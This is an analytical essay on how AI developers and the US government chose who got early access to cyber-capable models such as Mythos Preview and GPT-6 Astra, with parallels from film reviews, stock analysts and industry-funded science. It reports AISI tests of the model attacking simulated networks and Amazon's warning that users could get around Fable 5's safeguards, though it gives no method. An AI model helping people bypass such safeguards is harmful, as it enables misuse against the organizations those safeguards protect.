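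OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to members of a program called Daybreak Access, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and paying ChatGPT users were to follow "in the coming days". Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses got it first so they could fix weaknesses. The design software company Canva, which is neither a security firm nor a utility, also tested Astra before the wider release, according to IT Brief UK.

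### Who could check Anthropic's claims in April

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said the model had found nearly all of them without human guidance. Nobody without the model could repeat the search, but outsiders could check some of the results.

The people who maintain the affected software didn't need access to the model to do this. Anthropic had reported flaws to the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, all widely used, and the maintainers had fixed them by April 7. One of the flaws was 27 years old. For many flaws that still needed fixing, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters, each computed from a document describing a flaw. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes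 the document, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by April. It doesn't prove that the model found the flaw by itself, or show how many of the model's other reports were false alarms.

Partners could try the model on their own code, and many had done so for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic said that by June 2 they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This count is better evidence than a testimonial, because companies have little reason to exaggerate the faults in their own products. But it reached the public through Anthropic, whose June announcement did not break it down by partner.

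Partners' public statements can be much less informative. In May, OpenAI published praise for its models from executives at Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk. None of them gave a measurement, and Intel's executive mostly said they looked forward to working with OpenAI.

The most useful early check of Mythos Preview came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had early access to the model. According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute had run the same tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare the new model with earlier ones.

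The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model tries to find and exploit weaknesses in small practice systems. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete another simulation involving industrial equipment.

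The institute warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. These caveats are some evidence that early access had not made the institute lenient.

Experts without the model could only react to what others published. Willison (2026) wrote on launch day, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, that the restriction "sounds necessary to me", and a week later, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, that the institute's analysis backed up Anthropic's claims about finding flaws. Quinn, writing for the Scottish technology site Digit, read the same analysis and thought it was still unclear whether the model was a fundamental threat. In *Mythos or mirage*, on the website of the consultancy Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) warned security staff to look past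 the marketing and treated the institute's tests as the first real glimpse of the model.

These views are compatible, because a model can be exceptionally good at finding flaws and still fail against a company with alert defenders. But none of the three writers could try the model to investigate how it would do against such defenders, so the public debate was limited by what the institute chose to test.

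### What later tests and wider access changed

The institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model completed the company-network simulation in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on the company-network simulation could easily be luck. If both versions had a success rate of about 45%, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The industrial result is more informative because no model had completed that simulation before.

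The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute had twice raised its estimate of how quickly models were improving at hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that their abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend.

These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance, but it didn't stay unique for long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber a month after Project Glasswing began, and the model roughly matched Mythos Preview on cyberattack benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. In June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one security benchmark while using about a third as many output tokens. Anthropic had predicted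 in April that such abilities would soon spread.

The public first got access to a model of this class on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Fable 5 passed some high-risk security requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a user trying to test its hacking ability might have been testing Opus 4.8 instead. Wider access let people judge Fable 5 at ordinary programming but did little to help them check the claim that had justified the restrictions.

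The most damaging assessment came from Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing launch partner. Amazon warned US officials that users could get around the safeguards. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the reported method had revealed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

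Amazon's warning is some evidence that partners don't have a strong incentive to stay quiet to keep their access. But Amazon had little reason to fear losing its place, because it sells Anthropic's models through its own cloud service. A small security firm that had lobbied for months to get access might have said nothing.

### The "kingmaker" complaint

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes the economic objection. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Now they also compete on access to models, and Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets it. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

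A place on the partner list probably had commercial value from the start. Shares of cybersecurity firms fell in March after Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the launch partners Anthropic named in April, sell security products. If customers believed such models would change the industry, they had a reason to prefer a supplier that already had access to one.

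The complaint is much weaker for partners that use the model to repair their own software. When the Linux Foundation or Apple fixes a flaw, everyone who runs the software benefits, including companies that Anthropic left out. But a security vendor can also use what it learns to win customers from an excluded competitor. Anthropic could have reduced this advantage by letting vendors use Mythos Preview only on their own code, or by admitting every vendor that met a published standard. Its announcement described access as a way to secure partners' "foundational systems", but listed broader tasks too, such as testing systems by simulating attacks.

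Some partners had financial ties to Anthropic. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest telecommunications operator, invested $100 million in the company in 2023, according to 新智元's *Anthropic走出危机* (2026). Amazon and Google are also major investors. These ties justify suspicion, but they don't establish favoritism, because a developer choosing partners only by how many people rely on their software would have chosen all three anyway. A better test would be whether Anthropic turned down comparable companies that had not invested, but nobody has published the refusals.

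Competition between developers limits the power of each. SentinelOne, which was not among Anthropic's named launch partners, was working with OpenAI by May. But Cisco and CrowdStrike partnered with both companies, so large firms may be invited by several developers while small firms are invited by none.

Axios pointed out that selective access also lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from dangerous abilities while they consider going public. After the free credits, Anthropic charged two and a half times as much for Mythos Preview as it later charged for Fable 5. There is still no good measurement of how much the partner lists changed competition. A study could compare the contracts that partners and excluded firms of similar size won, and the flaws they found, before and after April.

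### Why a head start needs a short list

Anthropic's reply is that defenders need time to fix flaws before attackers get a similar model, and that each new recipient adds some risk of misuse. Suppose that every organization has a 0.1% chance in a given month of letting the model fall into the wrong hands. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999ᴺ

for N organizations, or about 5% for 50 and 18% for 200. The benefits don't grow as quickly, because a few companies maintain software that almost everyone uses. It makes sense to start with those companies.

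This argument supports a short list but gives a developer no basis for choosing between two similar security vendors. A short list also leaves out many of the likely victims. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, whereas many of Anthropic's first partners were among the best-defended companies in the world. When those companies fix shared software, small organizations benefit only if they install the updates. Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need the most advanced security tools.

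The length of the head start also matters, because Anthropic found that checking and fixing flaws took longer than finding them. Its first partners had Mythos Preview for more than two months before the release of Fable 5. OpenAI planned to give Astra's first users only a few days, which is enough time to find flaws but probably not to fix many of them. The AI Downside's blog post *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026) accepts that staged releases can be reasonable but objects to advertising a launch before most customers can use the product.

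### When the government chooses

President Trump's executive order of June 2 proposed that officials help select trusted partners, but it bars using that part of the order to create mandatory licenses. It also gives nobody a right to sue under it, including companies that officials leave out. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned companies that trusted partners might have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep working with the government.

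OpenAI released GPT-5.6 before officials had worked out the details. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. If Altman's reported words are accurate, officials could veto individual customers.

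OpenAI said that government selection should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders. It accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 as the quickest way to a general release. The objection is reasonable, but it applies to any short list, including the one OpenAI drew up for Astra ten weeks later.

Anthropic had less choice over who received Mythos 5. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed it to restore access to more than 100 US institutions listed in an annex to his letter, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The next day, the public still did not know which companies were on it, according to Fatimah's *US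 allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026).

Anthropic's earlier choice of partners still affected who had access during the ban. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept the older Mythos Preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited but then learned that it would not get access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban, saying it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

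A company and a government could choose the same partners for different reasons. The company may favor investors, large customers or people likely to praise its product, while the government may favor its own citizens, allies or political supporters. The known facts fit a concern about foreign users better than political favoritism, since the June ban depended on nationality and officials had worried about a Glasswing partner's links to China. But without published criteria, outsiders can't rule out political favoritism.

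The consequences for those left out also depend on who chooses the partners. A security firm that Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI, but it can't easily get around a government that restricts both. Voters and legislators can change government policy, though, and they have no such power over a company's choice of partners. When a developer and a government choose partners together, responsibility is harder to trace, because an excluded firm may not know whether the developer or an official objected. A record of who proposed each partner and who refused would show who was responsible.

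Critics of the government's role mostly asked for clearer rules. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, who supported regulation but said it was hard to build with "a moving target". Dan Shipper, who later had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, thought the government's involvement was important if it balanced safety with broad access. Anthropic wanted a process set by law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts, though its own selection of Glasswing partners was not transparent.

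The government lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. Anthropic then promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Bove also noted that the company was preparing to go public and had good reason to avoid another fight with the administration.

In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run projects like Glasswing. Such a body could choose partners without needing their business or political support. In October Anthropic expanded its own verification program instead. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, and existing Glasswing members move into a level called Specialized Access.

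## Access journalism, review copies and favored stock analysts

Film studios, game publishers and publicly traded companies gave selected outsiders early access long before AI developers did. Two disputes over films and games show how companies have used that access. Studies of stock analysts measure whether people who please a company get more from it and whether their opinions are less useful as a result, both of which the AI cases leave uncertain.

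### How reporters come to depend on the companies they cover

Access journalism is reporting that depends on a source's goodwill, which the journalist may soften a story to keep. A reporter who covers one industry deals with the same few companies for years and needs interviews, tips and briefings from them. Reviewers need the product before it goes on sale, because many readers want a verdict before they buy. A company rarely has to threaten anyone, since reporters can guess that they might lose access if they write a harsh article.

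Early copies also come with conditions. Kotaku Australia describes the usual ones for video games, such as an embargo on footage. Reviewers of *Death Stranding* could use only official screenshots in the week before its release. Kotaku's writer thought most of these rules were reasonable because they generally protect players from spoilers.

The harm from losing access varies widely. A film critic who is no longer welcome at screenings can buy a ticket on opening day and loses only a few days. If a finance director ignores a stock analyst's calls, the analyst may never learn what other analysts heard. Both situations occur in AI. A commentator dropped from OpenAI's preview list can use the model once it is on sale, but a security researcher outside Anthropic's partner program could not use Claude Mythos Preview at all.

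### Disney and the *Los Angeles Times*, 2017

In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* published a series on Disneyland's business arrangements with Anaheim, California. Disney said the paper had disregarded "basic journalistic standards", according to the Associated Press' *Film Critics Bar Disney From Awards Over L.A. Times Dispute* (2017). On November 3 the paper told readers that Disney had barred its writers and editors from advance screenings. *Coco* and a new *Star Wars* film were due within weeks. The paper said it would still review Disney's films, according to SHOOTonline, but its reviews would come out after those of critics who had seen the films early.

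Disney was punishing film critics for the work of news reporters. An editor considering an investigation then has to think about how the company might retaliate against colleagues in another department. A publication that both reviews AI models and investigates the companies that make them has the same problem.

On November 6 Alyssa Rosenberg of *The Washington Post* said she would not attend advance screenings of Disney films or publish advance reviews of them until the *Los Angeles Times* critics could do so too. *The New York Times* and the A.V. Club joined her, according to PBS's *Disney ends press screening ban on Los Angeles Times after backlash* (2017). The next morning, four critics' associations said they would not consider Disney's films for their year-end awards until the company publicly ended the ban. In their statement, which appears in JoBlo's *Disney re-grants access to LA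 Times after blackout*, they admitted that this was an extraordinary step. By the afternoon the director Ava DuVernay, whose next film Disney was about to release, had also criticized the company, Fortune (2017) reported. Disney lifted the ban that day.

The critics won because they controlled awards and advance reviews that Disney wanted. They also knew what to protest, because the paper had announced the ban and Disney had given its reason. AI reviewers are in a weaker position, because a developer can drop a critic without saying so or giving a reason, and no association of AI reviewers gives a prize that a developer needs.

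AI reviewers could still copy Rosenberg and hold back their launch-day reviews whenever a developer drops a colleague for criticizing it. As with a boycott by mathematicians, though, friendlier reviewers might take their places. Safety evaluators are harder to replace, so a joint refusal by METR and Apollo Research would put more pressure on a developer. Solidarity is least likely among companies with access to a restricted model, because they have more to lose. A security firm that left Anthropic's program in protest would have lost the use of the model, whereas Rosenberg was giving up only a few days' head start.

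### *Cyberpunk 2077*, 2020

The Polish studio CD Projekt Red released the video game *Cyberpunk 2077* on December 10, 2020, for PCs and the PlayStation 4 and Xbox One consoles. For months before that, the studio had controlled what reviewers saw, according to *How Cyberpunk 2077 Sold a Promise—and Rigged the System*. In June it had them play over a video stream from a PC that it controlled. In November it sent journalists nondisclosure agreements that let them use screenshots in their reviews but not their own gameplay footage.

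Before Cyberpunk 2077 launched, reviewers could get only the PC version. Developers typically send out copies for every platform a game runs on, according to Windows Central's *With Cyberpunk 2077's review restrictions, CD PROJEKT RED played the system* (2020). Few outlets got any copy. CD Projekt Red had promised one to the American site Destructoid but changed its mind the Friday before the embargo ended. However, Destructoid's *Where is our review for Cyberpunk 2077?* describes not getting a copy as normal for American outlets.

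The embargo ended on December 7. Gadgets 360 reported that the first reviews averaged 91 out of 100 on both main sites that collect scores, OpenCritic (45 publications) and Metacritic (44). Many reviewers mentioned bugs. Three days later, people who had bought the game for a PlayStation 4 or Xbox One found that it was full of bugs and ran much worse than on a PC. Windows Central called it "nothing short of a mess" on those consoles. The studio apologized, promised fixes and offered refunds until December 21.

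The score of 91 may have been fair for the PC version, and nothing suggests that the reviewers were dishonest or that the studio chose them for their sympathy. Console owners, though, had no other score to go by. TheSixthAxis' *Cyberpunk 2077 Review Round Up* gave a possible innocent explanation at the time, which was that the console copies may not have been ready because console games have to pass extra certification before release. But GamesBeat pointed out that the studio's apology gave no reason for showing only the PC version, and concluded that the company had used reviewers to help fool buyers.

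The rule against footage probably did less harm than the choice of version, although it drew a lot of criticism. Reviewers could describe the bugs but not show them in motion, which made the bugs less vivid. But PC footage would not have shown how the game ran on a console. Some of the other conditions were ordinary. Kotaku Australia noted that reviewers often get even less time with a long game, and that some publishers allow no reviews until release day, which leaves early buyers with none to read.

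The GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra previews had the same problem with versions. As with *Cyberpunk*, buyers could discover the problem within hours, so the main victims were people who had paid in advance. The public can't check a restricted model this way. If CD Projekt Red had sold the console version only to chosen customers who had signed nondisclosure agreements, the score of 91 might have gone unchallenged for months.

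Reviewers can protect readers by withholding an overall score until they have tested the version on sale. TheSixthAxis, which had asked for the PlayStation 4 version, told its readers that it had not played the game.

### What analysts gained by pleasing managers

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage firm, forecasts companies' earnings, and advises clients to buy, hold or sell their shares. Favoritism is much easier to measure among these analysts than among AI reviewers, because researchers can compare every earnings forecast with the earnings the company later reports. They can also compare analysts before and after American law changed in October 2000.

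Until 2000, a manager could tell a favored analyst in a private call that the next quarter looked good. The SEC, the American stock market regulator, explained the new law against this in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000). It warned that managers could use such information as a commodity to win favor, and that analysts might then slant their reports to keep receiving it. In the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006), the accounting researcher Dawn Matsumoto described how managers could punish critical analysts by barring them from meetings, canceling appointments, not returning their calls, or refusing to take their questions on conference calls.

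Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, tested whether managers reward praise with information. They could not listen to private calls, so they compared earnings forecasts, reasoning that a rewarded analyst's forecasts should improve relative to competitors' after a favorable recommendation. Across roughly 20,000 recommendations issued between September 1993 and June 2002, the forecasts of analysts who had upgraded a company's shares improved more than those of analysts who had downgraded them.

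Chen and Matsumoto found the difference only before disclosure law changed in October 2000, which points to private information as the cause. If analysts simply studied a company harder once they became enthusiastic about it, the difference should have continued after the change. But Chen and Matsumoto's data covered only about 20 months under the new rule, so they could have missed a smaller effect that persisted.

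Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, studied which kind of forecast bias managers rewarded. They expected managers to prefer forecasts that started too high and ended slightly too low. A low final forecast lets a company beat expectations when it reports earnings. Executives can usually sell their own shares only after that report, when the better-than-expected earnings and analysts' high first forecasts for the next year both support the share price.

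Ke and Yu ranked all the analysts covering each company by the error in their last forecast before the results, and converted the rank into a score:

accuracy = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) ÷ (number of analysts − 1).

The analysts covering each company were ranked on a scale from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. In annual forecasts from 1983 to mid-2000, analysts whose forecasts went from too high to too low scored about 6.5 points more than the others, after adjustments for experience, timing and other factors. The average company in the sample had about 21 analysts, so one place in the ranking was worth 5 points and the advantage was a little more than one place.

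These analysts also kept their jobs more often. Ke and Yu counted analysts as fired if they moved from a large brokerage to a small one or disappeared from the database, which happened to 15% of analysts in an average year. Analysts who used the pattern more by one standard deviation were about one percentage point less likely to be fired than equally accurate colleagues. Both benefits were generally larger where executives were selling a lot of shares, which gave managers more reason to want the pattern.

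Ke and Yu did not observe any favors either. A skilled analyst who overcorrected after hearing bad news could produce the same pattern honestly, but would have no obvious reason to do better when executives were selling shares. Ending on a low forecast doesn't explain the accuracy by itself, because analysts whose first and last forecasts were both too low did no better than those who went from too low to too high.

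The analysts who used the pattern tended to have more experience, work for larger brokerages, and appear more often on *Institutional Investor* magazine's list of star analysts. Ke and Yu suggest that managers prefer to trade favors with people whom investors listen to. Losing an invitation would hurt well-known AI testers least, but developers also have more reason to court them than to court obscure ones.

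### School ties before and after Regulation FD

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which took effect in October 2000, requires a company that gives important nonpublic information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, to give the same information to the public. The company must do this at the same time if the disclosure was intentional, and promptly, normally within 24 hours, if it was unintentional.

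Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010), in *Sell-Side School Ties*, used the rule to study an insider network. They recorded where analysts and the senior officers and directors of the companies they covered had studied. The average analyst covered about six companies and shared a school with someone at one of them. School ties make a useful test because they usually form long before the analyst starts covering the company, so they can't be a reward for a favorable report.

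They then used recommendations from 1993 to 2006 to build two imaginary portfolios, one of shares that analysts with a school tie had recommended buying and one of shares that analysts without a tie had recommended buying. Each share entered its portfolio after a one-day wait and stayed until the analyst downgraded or dropped it or the recommendation expired after twelve months.

The shares recommended by analysts with ties did better by up to 6.6% a year over the whole period. Before Regulation FD the gap was as high as 9.36% a year. Afterward it was nearly zero, although in an online appendix Cohen and colleagues put it at 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points a month, or about 1.7% to 3.1% a year, which they could not distinguish from chance. The fall in the gap was statistically significant when they counted ties to directors as well as senior officers, but not when they counted senior officers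 alone.

Regulation FD came as the technology boom was ending, which could also have changed how analysts performed. British evidence makes that explanation less likely, because the advantage persisted in the UK, which did not change its disclosure rules. *IR Papers* (2010), from IR Impact, a publication for companies' investor relations staff, gives the British gap as 24% a year. That figure is uncertain because the British sample averaged only 26 analysts a year.

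School ties also helped analysts become famous. Analysts with one standard deviation more ties had a 13.6% chance of making the *Institutional Investor* list, compared with 9.2%. This advantage also disappeared under Regulation FD, so their reputation had come partly from access. An AI commentator can build a reputation the same way, by winning an audience with early reviews and then seeming the obvious person to invite next time.

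### Informed and biased at the same time

In the 1990s, stock analysts with school ties to a company's management made better buy recommendations than other analysts, but no better sell recommendations. Lauren Cohen told IR Impact that managers may have kept bad news from their friends, or that the analysts may have heard it and kept quiet for fear of "the information spigot being turned off".

The analysts Ke and Yu studied were also both informed and biased. Suppose a company earns $1.00 a share. One analyst first forecasts $1.10 and finally $0.98, while another starts at $1.10 and ends at $1.05. The first analyst follows the pattern managers like, starting above actual earnings and ending below them, and also has the more accurate final forecast.

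Some insiders share their real opinions only in private. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2022) studied cases in China in which analysts advised the public to buy a stock while fund managers connected to them were selling it. In a contest for star analysts, the fund managers were more likely to vote for analysts who did this, which suggests they were returning a favor.

Whether readers should prefer insiders depends partly on how many opinions they can consult. Suppose that a group of reviewers share a bias and that their other errors are independent. The typical error of their average verdict is then

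√(bias² + spread² ÷ number of reviewers).

In a hypothetical example, insiders overrate a new AI model by 5 points out of 100, but their scores have a spread of only 4 points because they have used it for weeks. Outsiders who have tried it for an hour have no bias and a spread of 10 points.

| | Error of one reviewer | Error of the average of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 6.4 points | 5.1 points |
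| Outsiders | 10 points | 2 points |

Averaging many reviews cancels the reviewers' individual errors but not a bias they share. A reader who can average 25 reviews should therefore choose outsiders' reviews, although a reader with time for only one should choose an insider's. With a restricted model there are no outsiders to consult, so the shared bias remains however many partners publish their views.

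A reader who knew how biased insiders were could subtract that bias and would then do better with insiders in both columns. Investors can estimate stock analysts' bias from their long records. AI testers could build similar records by publishing predictions on launch day, such as the model's score on an independent benchmark or its average rating from paying users three months later. If a tester's predictions were usually too high, the average error would show by how much.

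### Favoritism that survived the rule

Regulation FD made analysts' ties to managers less valuable but did not end favoritism. It bans companies from privately disclosing material information, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. A manager may still give an analyst a minor detail that becomes useful when combined with what the analyst already knows. Researchers who surveyed more than 700 analysts had expected the rule to make private talks with managers much less useful, but found that these talks still influenced forecasts and recommendations, according to IR Impact's *Inside the black box of analyst decision making* (2014).

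Analysts whose firms host a company at investor conferences make more accurate forecasts about it than other analysts do, according to *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (Green, Jame and colleagues, 2014). The SEC has had difficulty enforcing Regulation FD, which restricts selective disclosure by companies. It lost its first court case under the rule, against Siebel Systems, in 2005, as *Managers’ Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

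Companies can show favoritism even on public conference calls, where everyone hears the same answers but the company chooses who asks questions. According to *Casting conference calls*, companies that called disproportionately on optimistic analysts later reported more disappointing earnings and corrected their accounts more often. Favoring friendly questioners was therefore a sign that a company might be hiding bad news. An investor who bet against those companies and on the others could have earned up to 18% a year.

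The same may be true of AI launches. A developer that invites an unusually friendly group to preview a model may do so because it expects trouble. Researchers could test this by comparing the guest lists for a series of launches with how well each model did later, but developers would first have to publish the lists.

### What equal disclosure would mean for model previews

Copying Regulation FD would not stop companies from giving selected people early access to AI models. The SEC narrowed the final rule so that it would not interfere with disclosures to the media, customers or governments. eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, the current text, also exempts disclosures to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. SEC staff have confirmed that a company may give analysts important information early if they agree to keep it secret until it is public,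 according to PwC's *Section 101. Rule 100* (2009). An embargo is such an agreement, so the rule would have allowed OpenAI to give the five GPT-5 testers the same two weeks with the model even if they had all been stock analysts.

A rule for AI would have to distinguish between facts about a model and time spent using it. Facts are easy to share equally. On launch day, a developer could publish everything it had told its testers, including briefings, suggested tasks and known faults, and list which versions they had used and when. The main objection to Regulation FD, that companies would tell everyone less, seems weaker here because developers want people to know how to use their products.

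Giving everyone access at the same time is harder. Nobody would have a head start to lose, so the retention incentive would mostly disappear. But the first reviews would be hasty, and on launch day readers would have little besides the developer's claims. One compromise is to keep the preview but bar testers from publishing until the public has had the model for, say, three days. Developers would still get early bug reports, and readers would still get reviews based on weeks of use, alongside the first independent opinions. But informed criticism of the developer's claims would be scarcer for those three days, and people who subscribe at launch would have to decide without it.

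Giving everyone equal access to a dangerous model would defeat the purpose of restricting it. An exemption in the original Regulation FD is a better precedent. It let companies give confidential information to credit rating agencies for use in their ratings, provided the agencies made the ratings public. The exemption has since been removed, but a similar arrangement would suit restricted models. Evaluators would get privileged access on condition that they published their conclusions, as the UK's AI Security Institute did for Mythos Preview, and details of unpatched software flaws would stay secret.

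Any such rule also needs people who can report a breach. The *Cyberpunk* reviewers and the Sora artists both accepted limits on what they could show. If a developer promised to publish everything it told its testers, only the testers would know whether it had, and they could speak up only if their nondisclosure agreements ended at launch.

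## Industry-funded science in medicine, tobacco and social media

Many scientists depend on companies for money, much as stock analysts depend on them for information. Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how that money affects published findings. Studies tend to favor the company that paid for them, which is known as the funding effect. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes hundreds of published comparisons since the mid-1990s. There is far less evidence on early access to AI models.

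### How large the funding effect is

The main summary of this work is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that had compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who sponsored them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favorable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and drew favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies favored the product, about 64% of sponsored studies would have favorable results and 67% would have favorable conclusions.

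Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% confidence intervals are 1.17 to 1.37 for results and 1.19 to 1.51 for conclusions. But Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as only moderate for results and low for conclusions. They found too few papers on side effects to tell whether sponsors' studies understate harm.

The effect looks larger in nutrition research, although the numbers are small. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) covers 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Two researchers rated each article's conclusion without knowing who had funded it, and another classified the sponsors without knowing the conclusions. The odds of a favorable rather than an unfavorable conclusion were 7.6 times as high for articles funded only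 by industry as for those with no industry funding.

The confidence interval for that figure runs from 1.3 to 46. Katan (2007) reports in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* that none of the 16 experiments sponsored solely by industry had an unfavorable conclusion, compared with 7 of the other 19. If two of the 16 had been unfavorable, the difference would not have been statistically significant by a standard test.

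The most extreme result concerns tobacco. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and 29 of those were by authors with ties to the tobacco industry. When Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, only the industry tie predicted a finding of no harm, with an odds ratio of 88.

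Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 88 doesn't mean that industry-linked reviews were 88 times as likely to find no harm. If one in eight independent reviews found no harm, an odds ratio of 88 would imply that about 93% of industry-linked reviews did. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 16 to 477, but even the low end is a very large effect.

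Of these, reviews most resemble assessments of AI models, because both depend heavily on judgment. All the reviewers could read the published research on passive smoking, yet they disagreed about what it showed. The industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger rather than changed anyone's mind, but the reviews would have been equally biased either way. A minority of such reviews can make a question look open. In a study of press coverage of passive smoking, Kennedy and Bero (1999) pointed out that journalists could create controversy by choosing whom to quote.

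### How a study can favor its sponsor without fraud

Cochrane found industry-sponsored studies no worse than other studies on most standard checks for bias, and better at blinding, which means hiding from patients or researchers who gets which treatment. The standard checks therefore miss whatever makes sponsored studies favor the sponsor's product. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports Cochrane's suggestion that sponsors can influence a study's question, design, conduct and analysis, the choice of results to report and the wording of the conclusion.

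A company can favor its new drug by testing it against a low dose of a rival. Even an honest trial will then find that the new drug works better. Readers need to know who chose the comparison, but few papers include this information. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials comparing cholesterol-lowering statins with other drugs. Ninety-five declared industry funding, but only 20 of those explained the sponsor's role.

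Companies can also leave unwelcome studies unpublished. Suppose that a share f of all completed studies is favorable, and that a sponsor publishes every favorable study but withholds a share u of the others. Then

favorable share of published studies = f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × (1 − u)).

If half of all studies are favorable and 43% of the unfavorable ones are withheld, the favorable share of published studies rises from 50% to about 64%. That alone would produce a ratio of 1.27, even if every published study is accurate.

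A sponsor can get similar results by finding scientists whose methods or views already suit it, funding them, and not interfering with their work. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Drug companies funded researchers whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and the money made some of them prominent in the field. Choosing friendly AI testers could produce a similar selection effect, but the effect of research funding can last for a whole career.

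Accurate research can also mislead by drawing attention away from other causes of harm. Coca-Cola funded research on how inactivity leads to obesity, which took attention away from sugar, and tobacco companies promoted research on how asbestos causes lung cancer, which took attention away from cigarettes.

### Why the correlation alone doesn't prove bias

Drug companies have good reason to pay for trials of products that already look promising. If 64% of their trials succeed because they choose better drugs, the ratio would be 1.27 even without bias. Lesser and colleagues acknowledged that food companies might similarly fund only the studies they expect to turn out well.

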